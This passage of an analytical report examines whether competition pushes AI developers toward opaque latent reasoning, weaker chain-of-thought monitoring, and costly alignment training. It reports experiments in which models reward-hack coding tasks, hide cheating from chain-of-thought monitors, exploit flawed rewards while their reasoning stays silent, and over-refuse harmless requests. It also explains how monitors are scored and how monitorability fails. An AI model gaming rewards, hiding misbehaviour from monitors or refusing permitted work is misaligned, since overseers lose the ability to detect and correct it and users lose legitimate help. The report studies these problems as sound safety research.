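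Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that Google's open Gemma 3 models have depths of at most 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its maximum depth is less than three times as great. Longer inputs add little depth, because depth grows with the logarithm of input length.

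Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, have since given a stricter rule for what counts as readable. The model must write tokens whose meanings come from its original training on human material, and no later step may treat them as a code for something else. They also allow slightly different basic operations, so their numbers are not comparable with Google's. For an ordinary transformer, Redwood Research, where they work, gives this approximation:

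depth = layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ context length + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. The width is how many numbers the hidden state contains. The table applies the formula to an invented model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and room for 131,072 tokens, and to the two looped designs above.

| Design | Calculation | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| Invented model, ordinary | 60 × 86 | 5,200 |
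| Same model, whole stack looped four times | 4 × 60 × 86 | 20,600 |
| Same model, 1,000 latent thoughts in a row | 1,000 × 60 × 86 | 5,200,000 |
| Ouro 2.6B, four loops | 4 × 48 × 77 | 14,800 |
| Geiping's model, 32 repetitions | 132 × 81 | 10,700 |

According to Redwood Research, no open reasoning model has a depth above 17,000. By this estimate, both looped models fall within that range, because they are small and loop only a few layers or a few times. A looped large commercial model could exceed it. The long chain of latent thoughts differs from both looped models because its depth keeps growing for as long as the model reasons.

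A model can also have a high opaque depth while writing text. Wang's full-bandwidth transformer produces a token at every step, and Wang and colleagues point out that it takes no more steps in total than an ordinary model. But its hidden state can carry a result from one step to the next without the result appearing in the text, so Redwood Research counts the whole chain of steps as opaque.

Redwood Research cites *Loss of Oversight* (2026), a report by Taylor and colleagues for the UK's AI Security Institute, for the claim that some changes in architecture could significantly reduce monitorability. Redwood's own analysis sorts candidate changes by how much they increase depth. The increase from loops depends on the number of loops. Some replacements for the standard attention layer, including the one in the open model Kimi K3, cause a moderate increase. The largest increases come from Coconut-style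 thoughts, invented tokens with no human meaning, memories stored as activations, and models that repeatedly update their own weights during a task.

Low depth doesn't guarantee that overseers can read the reasoning. By design, the measure doesn't account for a chain of thought becoming garbled during reinforcement learning, so that a developer can calculate the depth before training starts. The depth is also an upper limit set by the architecture, and a model may use much less. But a developer can't lower the calculated depth by training the model to write reassuring text.

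The published depths give little sign that competition has been pushing ordinary models toward opacity. Sheffield and colleagues find that the depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years. Developers got extra steps from longer written reasoning instead. The popular mixture-of-experts design, which saves money by using only part of the weights for each token, may even have helped limit depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,096 for one such model with 11 billion active parameters, less than half the depth of Gemma 3 12B. This was a single test design with relatively few layers, but it shows that a cheaper architecture is not always more opaque.

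### How large the advantage could become

Reasoning in text is easier to train in parallel. When an ordinary model trains on a document, every token is already known, so the computer can process all positions at once. If each position depends on the last hidden state of the one before, the computer has to process them in order. Coconut requires one pass for each latent thought and another for the remaining text, so six thoughts take seven sequential passes and a thousand would take 1,001.

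Wang and colleagues avoid most of this by running the whole document through the model a few times, shifting the hidden states forward one position each time. They found that three passes were enough for the states to settle, though they don't know why. A small share of training batches used three passes, and without them the model became unstable when it used the feedback for longer than it had in training.

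Looping a block of layers avoids this waiting problem because every repetition can cover the whole document, but it has caused other problems in training. ByteDance cut Ouro from eight loops to four after sudden jumps in the training loss. Two of Geiping's early runs also failed. In one, the model computed the same hidden state for every token, and in the other it learned to ignore the loop, so 32 repetitions were no better than one. Both teams found remedies, and a company with more computing power could search for better ones.

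The time and memory needed to run a looped model also limit its appeal. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that each extra loop adds the delay of another full pass through the shared block, and that standard software stores a separate set of cached activations for every loop. The extra storage could cancel the memory saving on a phone, where a small model would otherwise be most attractive. Geiping and colleagues found that their model could reuse the same cache space for several loops without doing worse on a conversation benchmark, so the memory problem may be easier to solve than the delay.

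Reasoning in text has a further advantage because the internet contains many examples of people working through problems in words, but no comparable data on hidden states. When Hao and colleagues left out the training stages with written steps, Coconut scored 14.4% on GSM8K, no better than a model trained only on answers. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) attributes such difficulties to a mismatch between continuous hidden states and training targets made of separate symbols. It proposes turning the latent steps into new tokens and adding them to the model's vocabulary. The paper presents this as interpretable, but a vocabulary without human meanings would still count as opaque under Redwood's rule.

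Text is also easier to debug, because an engineer can see where a written solution went wrong. Hidden states can be partly read. The first latent thought in Coconut often translates into intermediate numbers in the calculation, and Google DeepMind researchers argue that they can often interpret the latent states in DiffusionGemma, a model that refines a whole passage at once. Redwood Research doubts that such methods can fully replace a CoT and expects them to become less effective as models grow. Zhu and colleagues claim that Ouro's internal steps match its answers better than written reasoning does, and that more loops make its answers less harmful. Less harmful answers would be good for control, but the closer match helps an overseer only if somebody can read the steps.

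The main argument that latent reasoning has a large advantage is that the field is young. Leading companies have spent years improving written reasoning, while the evidence on latent designs comes from single runs and small models. In those runs, extra computation inside the model improved reasoning when the number of parameters was fixed. That improvement would be more valuable to a developer that can't fit a larger model on its chips, or has run short of training text, than a comparison at equal computation implies.

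Developers can also combine text and latent reasoning, as Ouro does by looping and writing out its reasoning. A company could run its existing design through two loops, keep a CoT that looks much the same as before, and get whatever gain the loops bring. Redwood Research estimates that even this doubling would add as much depth as years of ordinary growth. This change is easier than switching to pure latent reasoning, and customers would have little reason to notice it.

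For small models, then, the measured penalty for reasoning in text is at most perhaps a third of the training computation, and some experiments found no penalty or even a gain. In the two-developer game, saving a third would matter most in a close race, but it is far less than the overwhelming advantage that the bandwidth ratio suggests. None of these experiments comes near the scale of a leading commercial model, where the saving could disappear or grow. If the reports of recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra are right, at least one leading developer found the saving large enough to adopt the design.

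## Experiments on reinforcement learning and readable reasoning

Keeping a model's reasoning in text helps overseers only if they can read the text and it has some connection with what the model does. Both conditions depend on how the model is trained. Much of the recent progress in written reasoning came from outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards only results. Several experiments have measured how this training affects the chain of thought (CoT) and what developers give up when they try to keep it readable.

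### How a reward for results shapes the text

The Chinese company DeepSeek described its training method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, made 16 attempts at each question. A program checked the answers, and training compared each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an incorrect one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. Training makes every token in a correct attempt more likely, including any garbled phrases or foreign words. These odd phrases become more common if attempts containing them succeed more often than the rest, and the reward doesn't remove them if those attempts succeed equally often.

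This is selection among attempts within a single training run, so it would happen even in a company with no rivals. DeepSeek did limit it with a penalty for differing too much from an earlier copy of the model. But DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps of the 10,400-step run, so the model could still drift a long way in small stages. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

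### Why grading the reasoning can backfire

Grading the CoT as well as the answer is an obvious remedy for cheating, but it can reward a model for hiding its cheating. Suppose honest attempts at a programming task succeed 30% of the time, earning 0.3 on average, while cheating always earns 1. If the developer deducts 0.5 whenever a monitor finds cheating in the CoT, open cheating still earns 0.5, more than honesty, and cheating that the CoT doesn't reveal earns the full 1. A deduction above 0.7 would make open cheating earn less than honesty, but hidden cheating would still earn 1.

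In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that training a model against a chain-of-thought (CoT) monitor can leave it misbehaving while its CoT no longer shows the misbehavior. Bakker and Anwar later deliberately created an extreme case with a small open model. The model cheated in 86% of its attempts at a set of programming problems, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. This problem is the reason for OpenAI's policy against grading the CoT.

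Leaving the chain of thought (CoT) ungraded may not be enough to keep it monitorable. Drori and colleagues (2025) showed in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that training a model to give safe-looking answers can also make its reasoning look safe, because what it learns about one carries over to the other. The two countermeasures they tested improved both monitorability and task performance compared with regular training.

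### What readable reasoning costs

DeepSeek measured how much one kind of readability reduced a model's performance. It first trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero, on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then added a second reward to the one for correct answers, equal to the share of words in the CoT that were in the intended language. A CoT of 1,000 words with 100 in the wrong language would earn a language reward of 0.9 instead of 1.

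To test the effect of the language reward, DeepSeek trained a model with 7 billion parameters with and without it. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on, but with it the language stayed stable. Both versions did about equally well at mathematics. The version with the reward did worse at coding, by a margin that DeepSeek plotted in graphs and described only as slight.

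DeepSeek kept the reward in R1 because people prefer readable text. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. The decision to keep the reward is a small counterexample to the claim that competition selects against interpretable designs, since a company trying to catch up with the leader knowingly accepted lower performance to keep its model's reasoning readable. However, DeepSeek published R1's weights, so its users could read the chain of thought. A company that hides the chain of thought from its customers has less reason to make it readable.

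*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) measured a larger penalty. QwQ-32B-Preview, a Chinese reasoning model, switched languages in 77% of its answers to mathematics problems written in Chinese. An earlier model from the same family, trained without outcome-based reinforcement learning, did so in 9%. When the researchers blocked the reasoning model from using English words, its accuracy on the 500 problems fell by 5.6 percentage points. The same restriction raised its score on questions from China's university entrance examination.

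The loss of 5.6 points probably overstates what a developer would give up, because Li and colleagues took words away from a model that had already learned to rely on them, while DeepSeek's model could adapt to the language reward during training. The mixed text was also fairly easy for a bilingual person or an AI monitor to follow. Only about 4% of the tokens were in the other language, and many were technical terms, such as "polynomial long division" in the middle of a Chinese sentence.

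Mixing languages does seem to have some advantage. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) found that models reasoning in a mixture of Korean and English did better in most cases than models using only one. According to *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), mixing increases as tasks get harder. If training on harder problems rewards mixing more, models kept to one language could lose more performance.

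Before reasoning models were common, researchers had measured how much accuracy is lost when models are trained to write clear solutions. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained two models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school mathematics. They trained the smaller model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The larger model, the prover, received more reward for solutions that convinced the verifier, which had to be correct in its "helpful" role and incorrect in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then trained the verifier on solutions from both roles and repeated the cycle.

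The helpful prover learned to write solutions that a weaker model could check, and people working under time pressure also judged them more accurately. A prover rewarded only for correct answers solved more problems, but people found its solutions hard to evaluate. Kirchner and colleagues called the difference in accuracy between the two provers a legibility tax. The game also made the errors in the sneaky prover's solutions harder for people to spot.

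*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check, to try to avoid the penalty. This made solutions more legible without reducing accuracy, although nobody has yet measured the improvement with human readers. The rewritten solution helps someone check the answer, but it shows little about how the first model found the answer or what that model was trying to do, which an overseer looking for deception needs to know.

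The monitorability tax that OpenAI identified takes a different form, since the developer pays for a smaller model to reason at greater length. Guan and colleagues, who carried out that work, used 13 evaluations and a metric that multiplies two rates:

score = true-positive rate × true-negative rate

The true-positive rate is the share of bad episodes that a monitor flags, and the true-negative rate is the share of harmless episodes that it doesn't flag. A monitor with a true-positive rate of 80% and a true-negative rate of 90% scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). One that flags everything scores 0, and one that decides by coin flip scores 0.25.

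When a test compares a model under some influence with a control, the metric also corrects for misbehaviour that would have happened without the influence. Suppose the influenced model cheats in 60% of episodes and the control cheats in 15%, so the influence accounts for 75% of the cheating. If a monitor flags 60% of the cheating, the metric divides that figure by 75% and gives a true-positive rate of 80%.

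A model's computation per token grows roughly with its size. A hypothetical model one-third the size of another that writes four times as many tokens would use about a third more computation per answer. This extra computation would matter most to a company that answers billions of questions, while a company that uses its best model for a few important tasks might hardly notice it. The smaller model also costs less to train, which offsets part of the added expense.

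### When the reward is wrong

A developer can leave the CoT ungraded and still lose the ability to monitor it. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained pairs of models from the same starting point. One model in each pair received a reward that matched the task, and the other received a flawed reward that favoured something else. They used three open models and three tasks:

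- **Length.** The prompt set a word limit, but the flawed reward favoured answers that exceeded it.
- **Judging.** The model scored two chatbot answers that people had liked equally, and the flawed reward favoured answers from Google's Gemini over those from Anthropic's Claude.
- **Coding.** The prompt asked for a correct program, but the flawed reward went only to programs that passed some tests and failed others.

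The models with flawed rewards learned to exploit them in 87% of attempts on average. A monitor reading their chains of thought flagged only 18% of these exploits, even though nobody had trained the models against a monitor. On the length task, the chain of thought was mainly about keeping to the limit, yet the answer could be three times too long. In some coding runs, the chain of thought shrank to phrases such as "Output code."

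Using a version of OpenAI's metric, Yan and Hewitt tested whether the monitor could tell which reward a model had trained on. The average score was 0.17, lower than a coin flip would get, because the monitor rarely flagged anything. A much weaker monitor scored only 0.12 lower, which suggests that a better monitor helps little when the CoT doesn't contain the relevant information.

These rewards were far worse than anything a developer would knowingly use, since a company that rewarded faulty programs would soon have a product that wrote them and would lose customers. Smaller errors could last longer, particularly in complex tasks that can't be checked perfectly. The problem also doesn't depend on a direct conflict between the prompt and the reward. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the average score for the length task fell from 0.32 to 0.23.

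Their remedy starts by identifying what the flawed reward favours. After one training run, a language model compares attempts that earned different rewards and proposes eight descriptions of what earns more. The researchers keep the description that most increases an untrained model's reward. They then train again from the start, adding the description to half the prompts when the model generates its attempts and leaving it out when the model learns from them. The model learns to mention the real objective in its CoT even when the prompt doesn't.

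This raised the share of cases that the monitor caught from 18% to 85%. The models still exploited the reward in 79% of attempts, so the training made the misbehaviour visible but did little to stop it. It also led to more false alarms about correctly trained models, especially on the judging task. The main expense is the second training run. But a developer that has an accurate description of a flawed reward can correct the reward instead, and competition gives it a reason to do so because the correction would improve the product as well as its oversight.

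### Paying for shorter reasoning

Competition on price most directly affects the length of the chain of thought. A common way to shorten it is to reduce the reward for long attempts. Bakker and Anwar did this with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Their penalty applied only when every attempt at a question was correct, and it rose from 0 at the median length to 1 for the longest attempt. If the median was 400 tokens and the longest attempt took 800, a correct attempt of 600 tokens would earn 0.5 instead of 1.

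The table shows results on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and on AIME. The last row shows results after adding the training that Bakker and Anwar designed to restore monitorability. The CoT lengths and controllability figures come from a test of whether models can shape their CoTs when instructed to.

| Version of GPT-OSS-120B | Median CoT length, tokens | GPQA accuracy | AIME accuracy | CoT controllability, adjusted for length |
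|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 681 | 50.4% | 77.9% | 3.2% |
| After 100 steps with the penalty | 315 | 46.5% | 60.8% | 6.5% |
| After 200 steps with the penalty | 230 | 44.3% | 58.8% | 6.1% |
| After 200 steps, then restored | 311 | 46.6% | 64.2% | 7.0% |

To measure monitorability, another model rated whether each CoT was understandable and contained the reasoning needed for the answer. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average for GPQA fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 steps, a modest decline given that the CoT was only a third as long. Accuracy on AIME fell by 19 points, so customers might well have complained before overseers did. The ratings don't measure how much harder it became to catch misbehaviour, because they came from ordinary science and mathematics questions.

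Heavy compression also damaged performance in other experiments. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) found that shorter answers were more often correct early in training, when there was redundant text to remove. This relationship weakened as training continued, and stronger penalties lowered accuracy more for the same reduction in length. In *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a length penalty cut a small model's solutions to school mathematics problems from 78 tokens to 29, and its accuracy from 54% to 36%.

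This gives developers a selfish reason not to compress the CoT too far, but it may also push them towards latent reasoning. *Selective Latent Thinking* uses its result to argue that a penalty on written reasoning is not enough, and proposes compressing part of the reasoning into hidden activations instead. A developer that can't reduce the cost of written reasoning any further might accept that argument.

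The controllability test in the table is CoT-Control, from a 2026 OpenAI study. It measures how often a model follows instructions about how to write its reasoning, so low scores are better for oversight. In that study, reinforcement learning lowered controllability, which is evidence against the idea that such training makes a CoT less trustworthy in every respect. A later OpenAI study found that it could also raise controllability, so the effect probably depends on the kind of training.

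Longer CoTs also make the instructions harder to follow. In CoT-Control, compliance is on average proportional to CoT length raised to the power −0.368, so doubling the length reduces compliance by a little over a fifth. After Bakker and Anwar adjusted their figures for this effect, the compressed versions of GPT-OSS-120B still followed the instructions about twice as often as the original. The rates are low, however, and the adjustment is approximate because the exponent is an average from other tests.

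### Training monitorability back in

Bakker and Anwar's method rewards a CoT for being informative about the answer that follows it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) had earlier shown in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that monitoring is possible only if the CoT and the answer share some information, but that this isn't sufficient because a monitor may fail to extract that information.

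The model makes several attempts at each prompt. Training then calculates how likely each answer would be after its own CoT and after the CoTs from the other attempts:

reward = log(probability after its own CoT / average probability after all the CoTs) / answer length

Suppose there are four attempts, and a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own CoT and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the answer were equally likely after all four CoTs, the reward would be zero, because reading the CoT would not help an overseer predict the answer.

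Two additions make the method more robust. Training concentrates on the least informative CoTs, since an overseer needs to understand the bad cases as well as the average one. It also penalises the model for changing which answers it gives after a given CoT, because the model could otherwise earn the reward by inventing a private code that links its CoTs to its answers. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

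Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose CoTs they had deliberately made less useful to a monitor.

| How the CoT had become less monitorable | Before the extra training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | CoTs two-thirds shorter | 56% of the lost monitorability regained on GPQA, 80% of the token savings kept |
| Training against a monitor | Monitor caught 1.4% of cheating | Monitor caught 37% |
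| Training on documents about monitoring | Monitor caught 40% of deceptive answers | Monitor caught 93% |

The second and third models also misbehaved less often. The second model's cheating rate fell from 86% to 27%, and the share of its programs that were correct rose from 11% to 49%. Most of this improvement came from writing different CoTs. Given the same CoTs, the original model would also have written correct programs. But the monitor missed almost two-thirds of the remaining cheating. When the researchers removed the penalty against private codes, the monitor caught 55% of the cheating, but false alarms rose to 20% and only 21% of programs were correct.

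The results for the first model need an independent check. The paper's main text reports an average GPQA rating of 3.480 for the compressed model, but an appendix table reports 3.465 after the extra training, which would mean the training produced no recovery. The two figures may come from different rounds of scoring, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The method caused no clear loss of accuracy. On the original GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger version of the training lowered the GPQA score by 0.8 points and raised the AIME score by 2.9, changes small enough to be chance. It also lengthened CoTs on GPQA from an average of 71 sentences to 115, while the milder version lengthened them to 81. For a developer, the main drawback of gaining monitorability this way would therefore be longer answers, as with the smaller models in OpenAI's comparison.

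*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tested three other methods, which train models to describe how something added to the prompt influenced them. Monitorability generally improved, though the amount varied with the method, the model and the monitor. Unlike Bakker and Anwar's method, these need examples of the influence that the CoT should reveal, which is a disadvantage if overseers can't predict what kind of misbehaviour to look for. But Bakker and Anwar have yet to show that the gains from their method survive further reinforcement learning, or extend to capable agents whose CoTs became less monitorable during normal development.

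### Whether outcome-based training is to blame

Some evidence suggests that rewarding models for their results can make their CoTs more useful to overseers. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that outcome-based reinforcement learning unintentionally raised monitorability in some conditions, possibly because the models' reasoning became narrower and more predictable. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether individual reasoning steps were necessary for the answer. For OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, 74% to 88% of steps were necessary on five of six tasks. For general-purpose models, fewer than 18% were. That comparison is suggestive at best, because outsiders don't know exactly how companies trained their closed models.

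These findings are compatible with Yan and Hewitt's. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* studied training with verifiable rewards, where the model earned the reward by reasoning about the task and finding the correct answer. In Yan and Hewitt's experiment, the rewarded behaviour differed from the task in the prompt. The model's CoT described the task in the prompt, but its answer followed the rewarded behaviour. The important difference between the studies may be whether the reward measured what the developer asked for.

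The gains also seem weakest in the kind of training leading developers increasingly use. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that longer reasoning during training could reduce the gain even when it improved performance, and that very hard tasks produced almost no gain. *open weight training practices and implications for cot*, a forum review of published training methods, mentions gibberish in GPT-5's chain of thought but judges that models still mostly reason understandably where it matters.

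Outcome-based training therefore doesn't have to harm oversight. It does nothing to keep CoTs readable, but most of the measured damage comes from grading the CoT, heavy length penalties and flawed rewards. Developers can avoid the first two without losing accuracy, though they must pay for longer CoTs. Flawed rewards are harder to avoid because developers need huge numbers of training tasks and can't check all of them perfectly. A company in a hurry might check fewer, so competition could make CoTs less useful even if no one chose an opaque design. None of these experiments tested whether that happens.

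## Experiments on whether alignment training lowers capability

Developers also train models to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and tell the truth. This alignment training doesn't necessarily make a model's reasoning easier to read, so its price is separate from the monitorability tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines that price, the alignment tax, as a subtraction:

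alignment tax = score on general tests before alignment training − score after it

A model whose test score falls from 70% to 67% after alignment training has an alignment tax of three percentage points. If the score rises, the tax is negative, and competition gives developers a reason to do more alignment training. The measured tax depends on which tests the researchers choose and which earlier version of the model they start from.

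### Early measurements

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, described a concern that alignment might impose a "tax" on performance. They tested a mild intervention, a 4,600-word prompt with 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. On Python programming tests, small models did worse with the prompt, apparently because it confused them, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better with it. They warned that more intensive methods might still lower performance.

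OpenAI used a more intensive method for InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. People wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers. A second model learned to predict the rankings, and its predictions served as the reward in reinforcement learning. Human judges preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

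The training lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing in updates on GPT-3's original training text. The adjusted model beat GPT-3 on one test of common sense but still scored lower on translation and two reading tests. Training the largest version took about 1.6% as much computation as training GPT-3.

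The benchmark losses probably mattered little to customers. Such benchmarks mostly test classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of OpenAI's customers' use of the models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A rival that skipped the training would have had a less attractive product, so d is negative in this case of the two-developer game.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also trained models to avoid harm. The training caused "severe" drops in their small models' test performance, but the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better on tests without worked examples and equally well on tests with worked examples. The same training made models specialised in code better at programming. Bai and colleagues warned that research on small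 models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones, and suggested that larger models might lose less capability because they forget less when they learn something new.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues found human-feedback training lowered performance on translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging models worked best of the remedies they tried, but a slight loss remained.

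*aiXamine* (2026) compared models of different sizes within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, and models with the same architecture but different later training. Very small models may lack the capacity for complex safety behaviour, but among larger models the developer's training choices affected safety more than size did.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) asks how the work needed to reach a fixed safety target grows with model size N, using the formula

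alignment burden = a × N^α,

where a and α differ from one kind of risk to another. In one set of experiments on text classifiers, the computation needed to keep attacks below a 10% success rate grew with an α of 0.60. A model ten times larger would need about four times as much of this computation, so if the developer's budget also grew tenfold, the safety work would take a smaller share of it. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the estimate was 0.89. That would mean nearly eight times as much work, and the paper treats it as too uncertain to say whether growth helps. It makes no claim about current leading models.

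### Reasoning models that lost accuracy

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent losses in capability. The team took s1.1-32B, an open model that other researchers had built by training a Qwen model on worked reasoning, and trained it for five passes through 1,000 harmful questions with one of two sets of answers. In DirectRefusal, each answer is a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. SafeChain's answers contain long reasoning written by a larger DeepSeek model.

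| Version of the model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered average accuracy by 31 points, more than the reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered accuracy by seven points and left almost a third of the answers harmful. The reasoning training had made the model much less safe, so a company that stopped after that step would have the version that was both most capable and most harmful.

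The loss depended heavily on the data. When Huang and colleagues applied SafeChain to a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, its GPQA score fell by only one point, or about two questions if the test had the usual 198. They suggest that the training did less damage because the examples resembled the model's own writing. It also reduced harmful answers less, from 51% to 42%. A third model, LIMO, lost eight points on GPQA and gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

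DirectRefusal taught the model to think in one fixed way, with no mathematics or science problems mixed in to preserve other ways of thinking. This is a more likely reason it was so damaging than its short reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites research in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance of safety and accuracy, so short reasoning is probably not the cause.

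Huang and colleagues call the trade-off seemingly unavoidable for this sequence of training. Their experiment, in which the safety training took ten minutes on eight chips, is better evidence of how much crude safety training reduces capability. A large developer would notice a 31-point drop immediately and change the training method. A small company adapting an open model might instead skip safety training if the first attempt ruined the product, because that would be easier than finding a better method.

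### Ways to avoid the loss

Several researchers treat the alignment tax as a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills while it learns new ones. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) takes this view and compares ordinary safety training with LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. The simplest LoRA correction, of rank 1, multiplies one column by one row and learns only 8,192 numbers, which leaves training far fewer ways to disrupt the model's existing skills.

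In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) applied this method to models already trained to reason. It made them about as safe as changing all the weights did, while their reasoning stayed close to its original level. Rank-1 corrections were enough to achieve this, and the result held across several model sizes and architectures and four reasoning benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. This contradicts the idea that safety training after reasoning training must substantially weaken reasoning, and the method is simple enough for a small company to use.

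Developers can also begin alignment earlier. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic documents to the text from which a model first learns language. This improved alignment with only a marginal effect on general capability, and it needed no new algorithm or architecture. The paper counts complexity as part of the alignment tax, because developers are more likely to adopt a method that fits their existing process. Developers in a race could therefore reject a technique that doesn't reduce accuracy but takes a month to set up.

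Low capability loss doesn't guarantee that training has made a model safer in every respect. *Thomson* (2026) reports retraining models at two scales to meet a new alignment target. The models gained roughly 75 points on that target, while their general capability stayed within a point of its starting level. The competing methods achieved their gains by making the models refuse fewer unsafe requests. A capability test alone would not have detected this loss of safety. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring safety, user preferences and usefulness together, without assuming that a loss of usefulness is unavoidable.

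### Anthropic's automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran the broadest recent test in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them on open models with 2 billion to 7 billion parameters. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen.

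Anthropic claims in its public summary that the fixes worked without degrading capabilities, but the full results are less clear. Across the ten reported methods, general knowledge scores held steady or rose in eight cases, and school mathematics scores did so in seven. The fix for reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, lowered the mathematics score by ten points. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as a required format, fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

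These methods passed because the check was lenient. It rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for its score lay entirely below the interval for the original model. IFEval had 200 prompts, so each interval extended roughly six or seven points in either direction, and a method failed only if its score dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in capability but does not show that capability is unchanged.

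No single drop was statistically significant, but all ten instruction-following scores fell. If the fixes had no effect, that would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 trials, or somewhat more often because several of the ten tests started from the same model. Customers notice when a model ignores instructions, so a small loss here could matter more than a similar loss on a science quiz.

A follow-up addressed all ten failures together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best one used around 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Research time is much of what alignment requires, and Chen and colleagues estimated that an automated researcher costs about $4 an hour, compared with the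 $150 they paid human experts. Cheaper research would make it easier for a company to keep up its safety work during a race, although automated researchers could also speed up work on capability.

### When a refusal counts as a loss

A model can appear safer by refusing more requests, including harmless ones, and many capability tests would miss this. A model that refuses harmless questions about medicine or chemistry can still score well on AIME, because mathematics problems don't look dangerous. *Safety Tax* doesn't include this loss of helpfulness in its estimates, and the loss might be considerable for a model trained only on refusals.

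Chen and colleagues gave teams of agents a week to improve two larger models. They measured progress on a scale where 100 would mean removing all ten kinds of failure, and they rejected any version that refused significantly more harmless requests than the original model.

| Model | Best accepted version | Highest-scoring rejected version |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | 21.6 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7 | 54.4 |

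For the 32-billion-parameter model, excessive refusal contributed to 69 of 73 rejections. The highest-scoring rejected version reduced the measured tendency to help with harmful tasks by 43%, compared with only 9% for the best accepted version. The four highest-scoring versions of the larger model also got worse at school mathematics.

The limit on refusals prevented a loss of usefulness but made the system less safe. Commercial developers face a similar choice, since customers see unnecessary refusals every day and can switch to a rival. Competition therefore discourages overcautious models, which is good for users, but it may also make developers settle for weaker protection against misuse. Chen and colleagues note that a week of searching doesn't establish the best achievable balance, so a better method might reduce harm as much without the extra refusals.

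### Whether alignment is itself a competitive advantage

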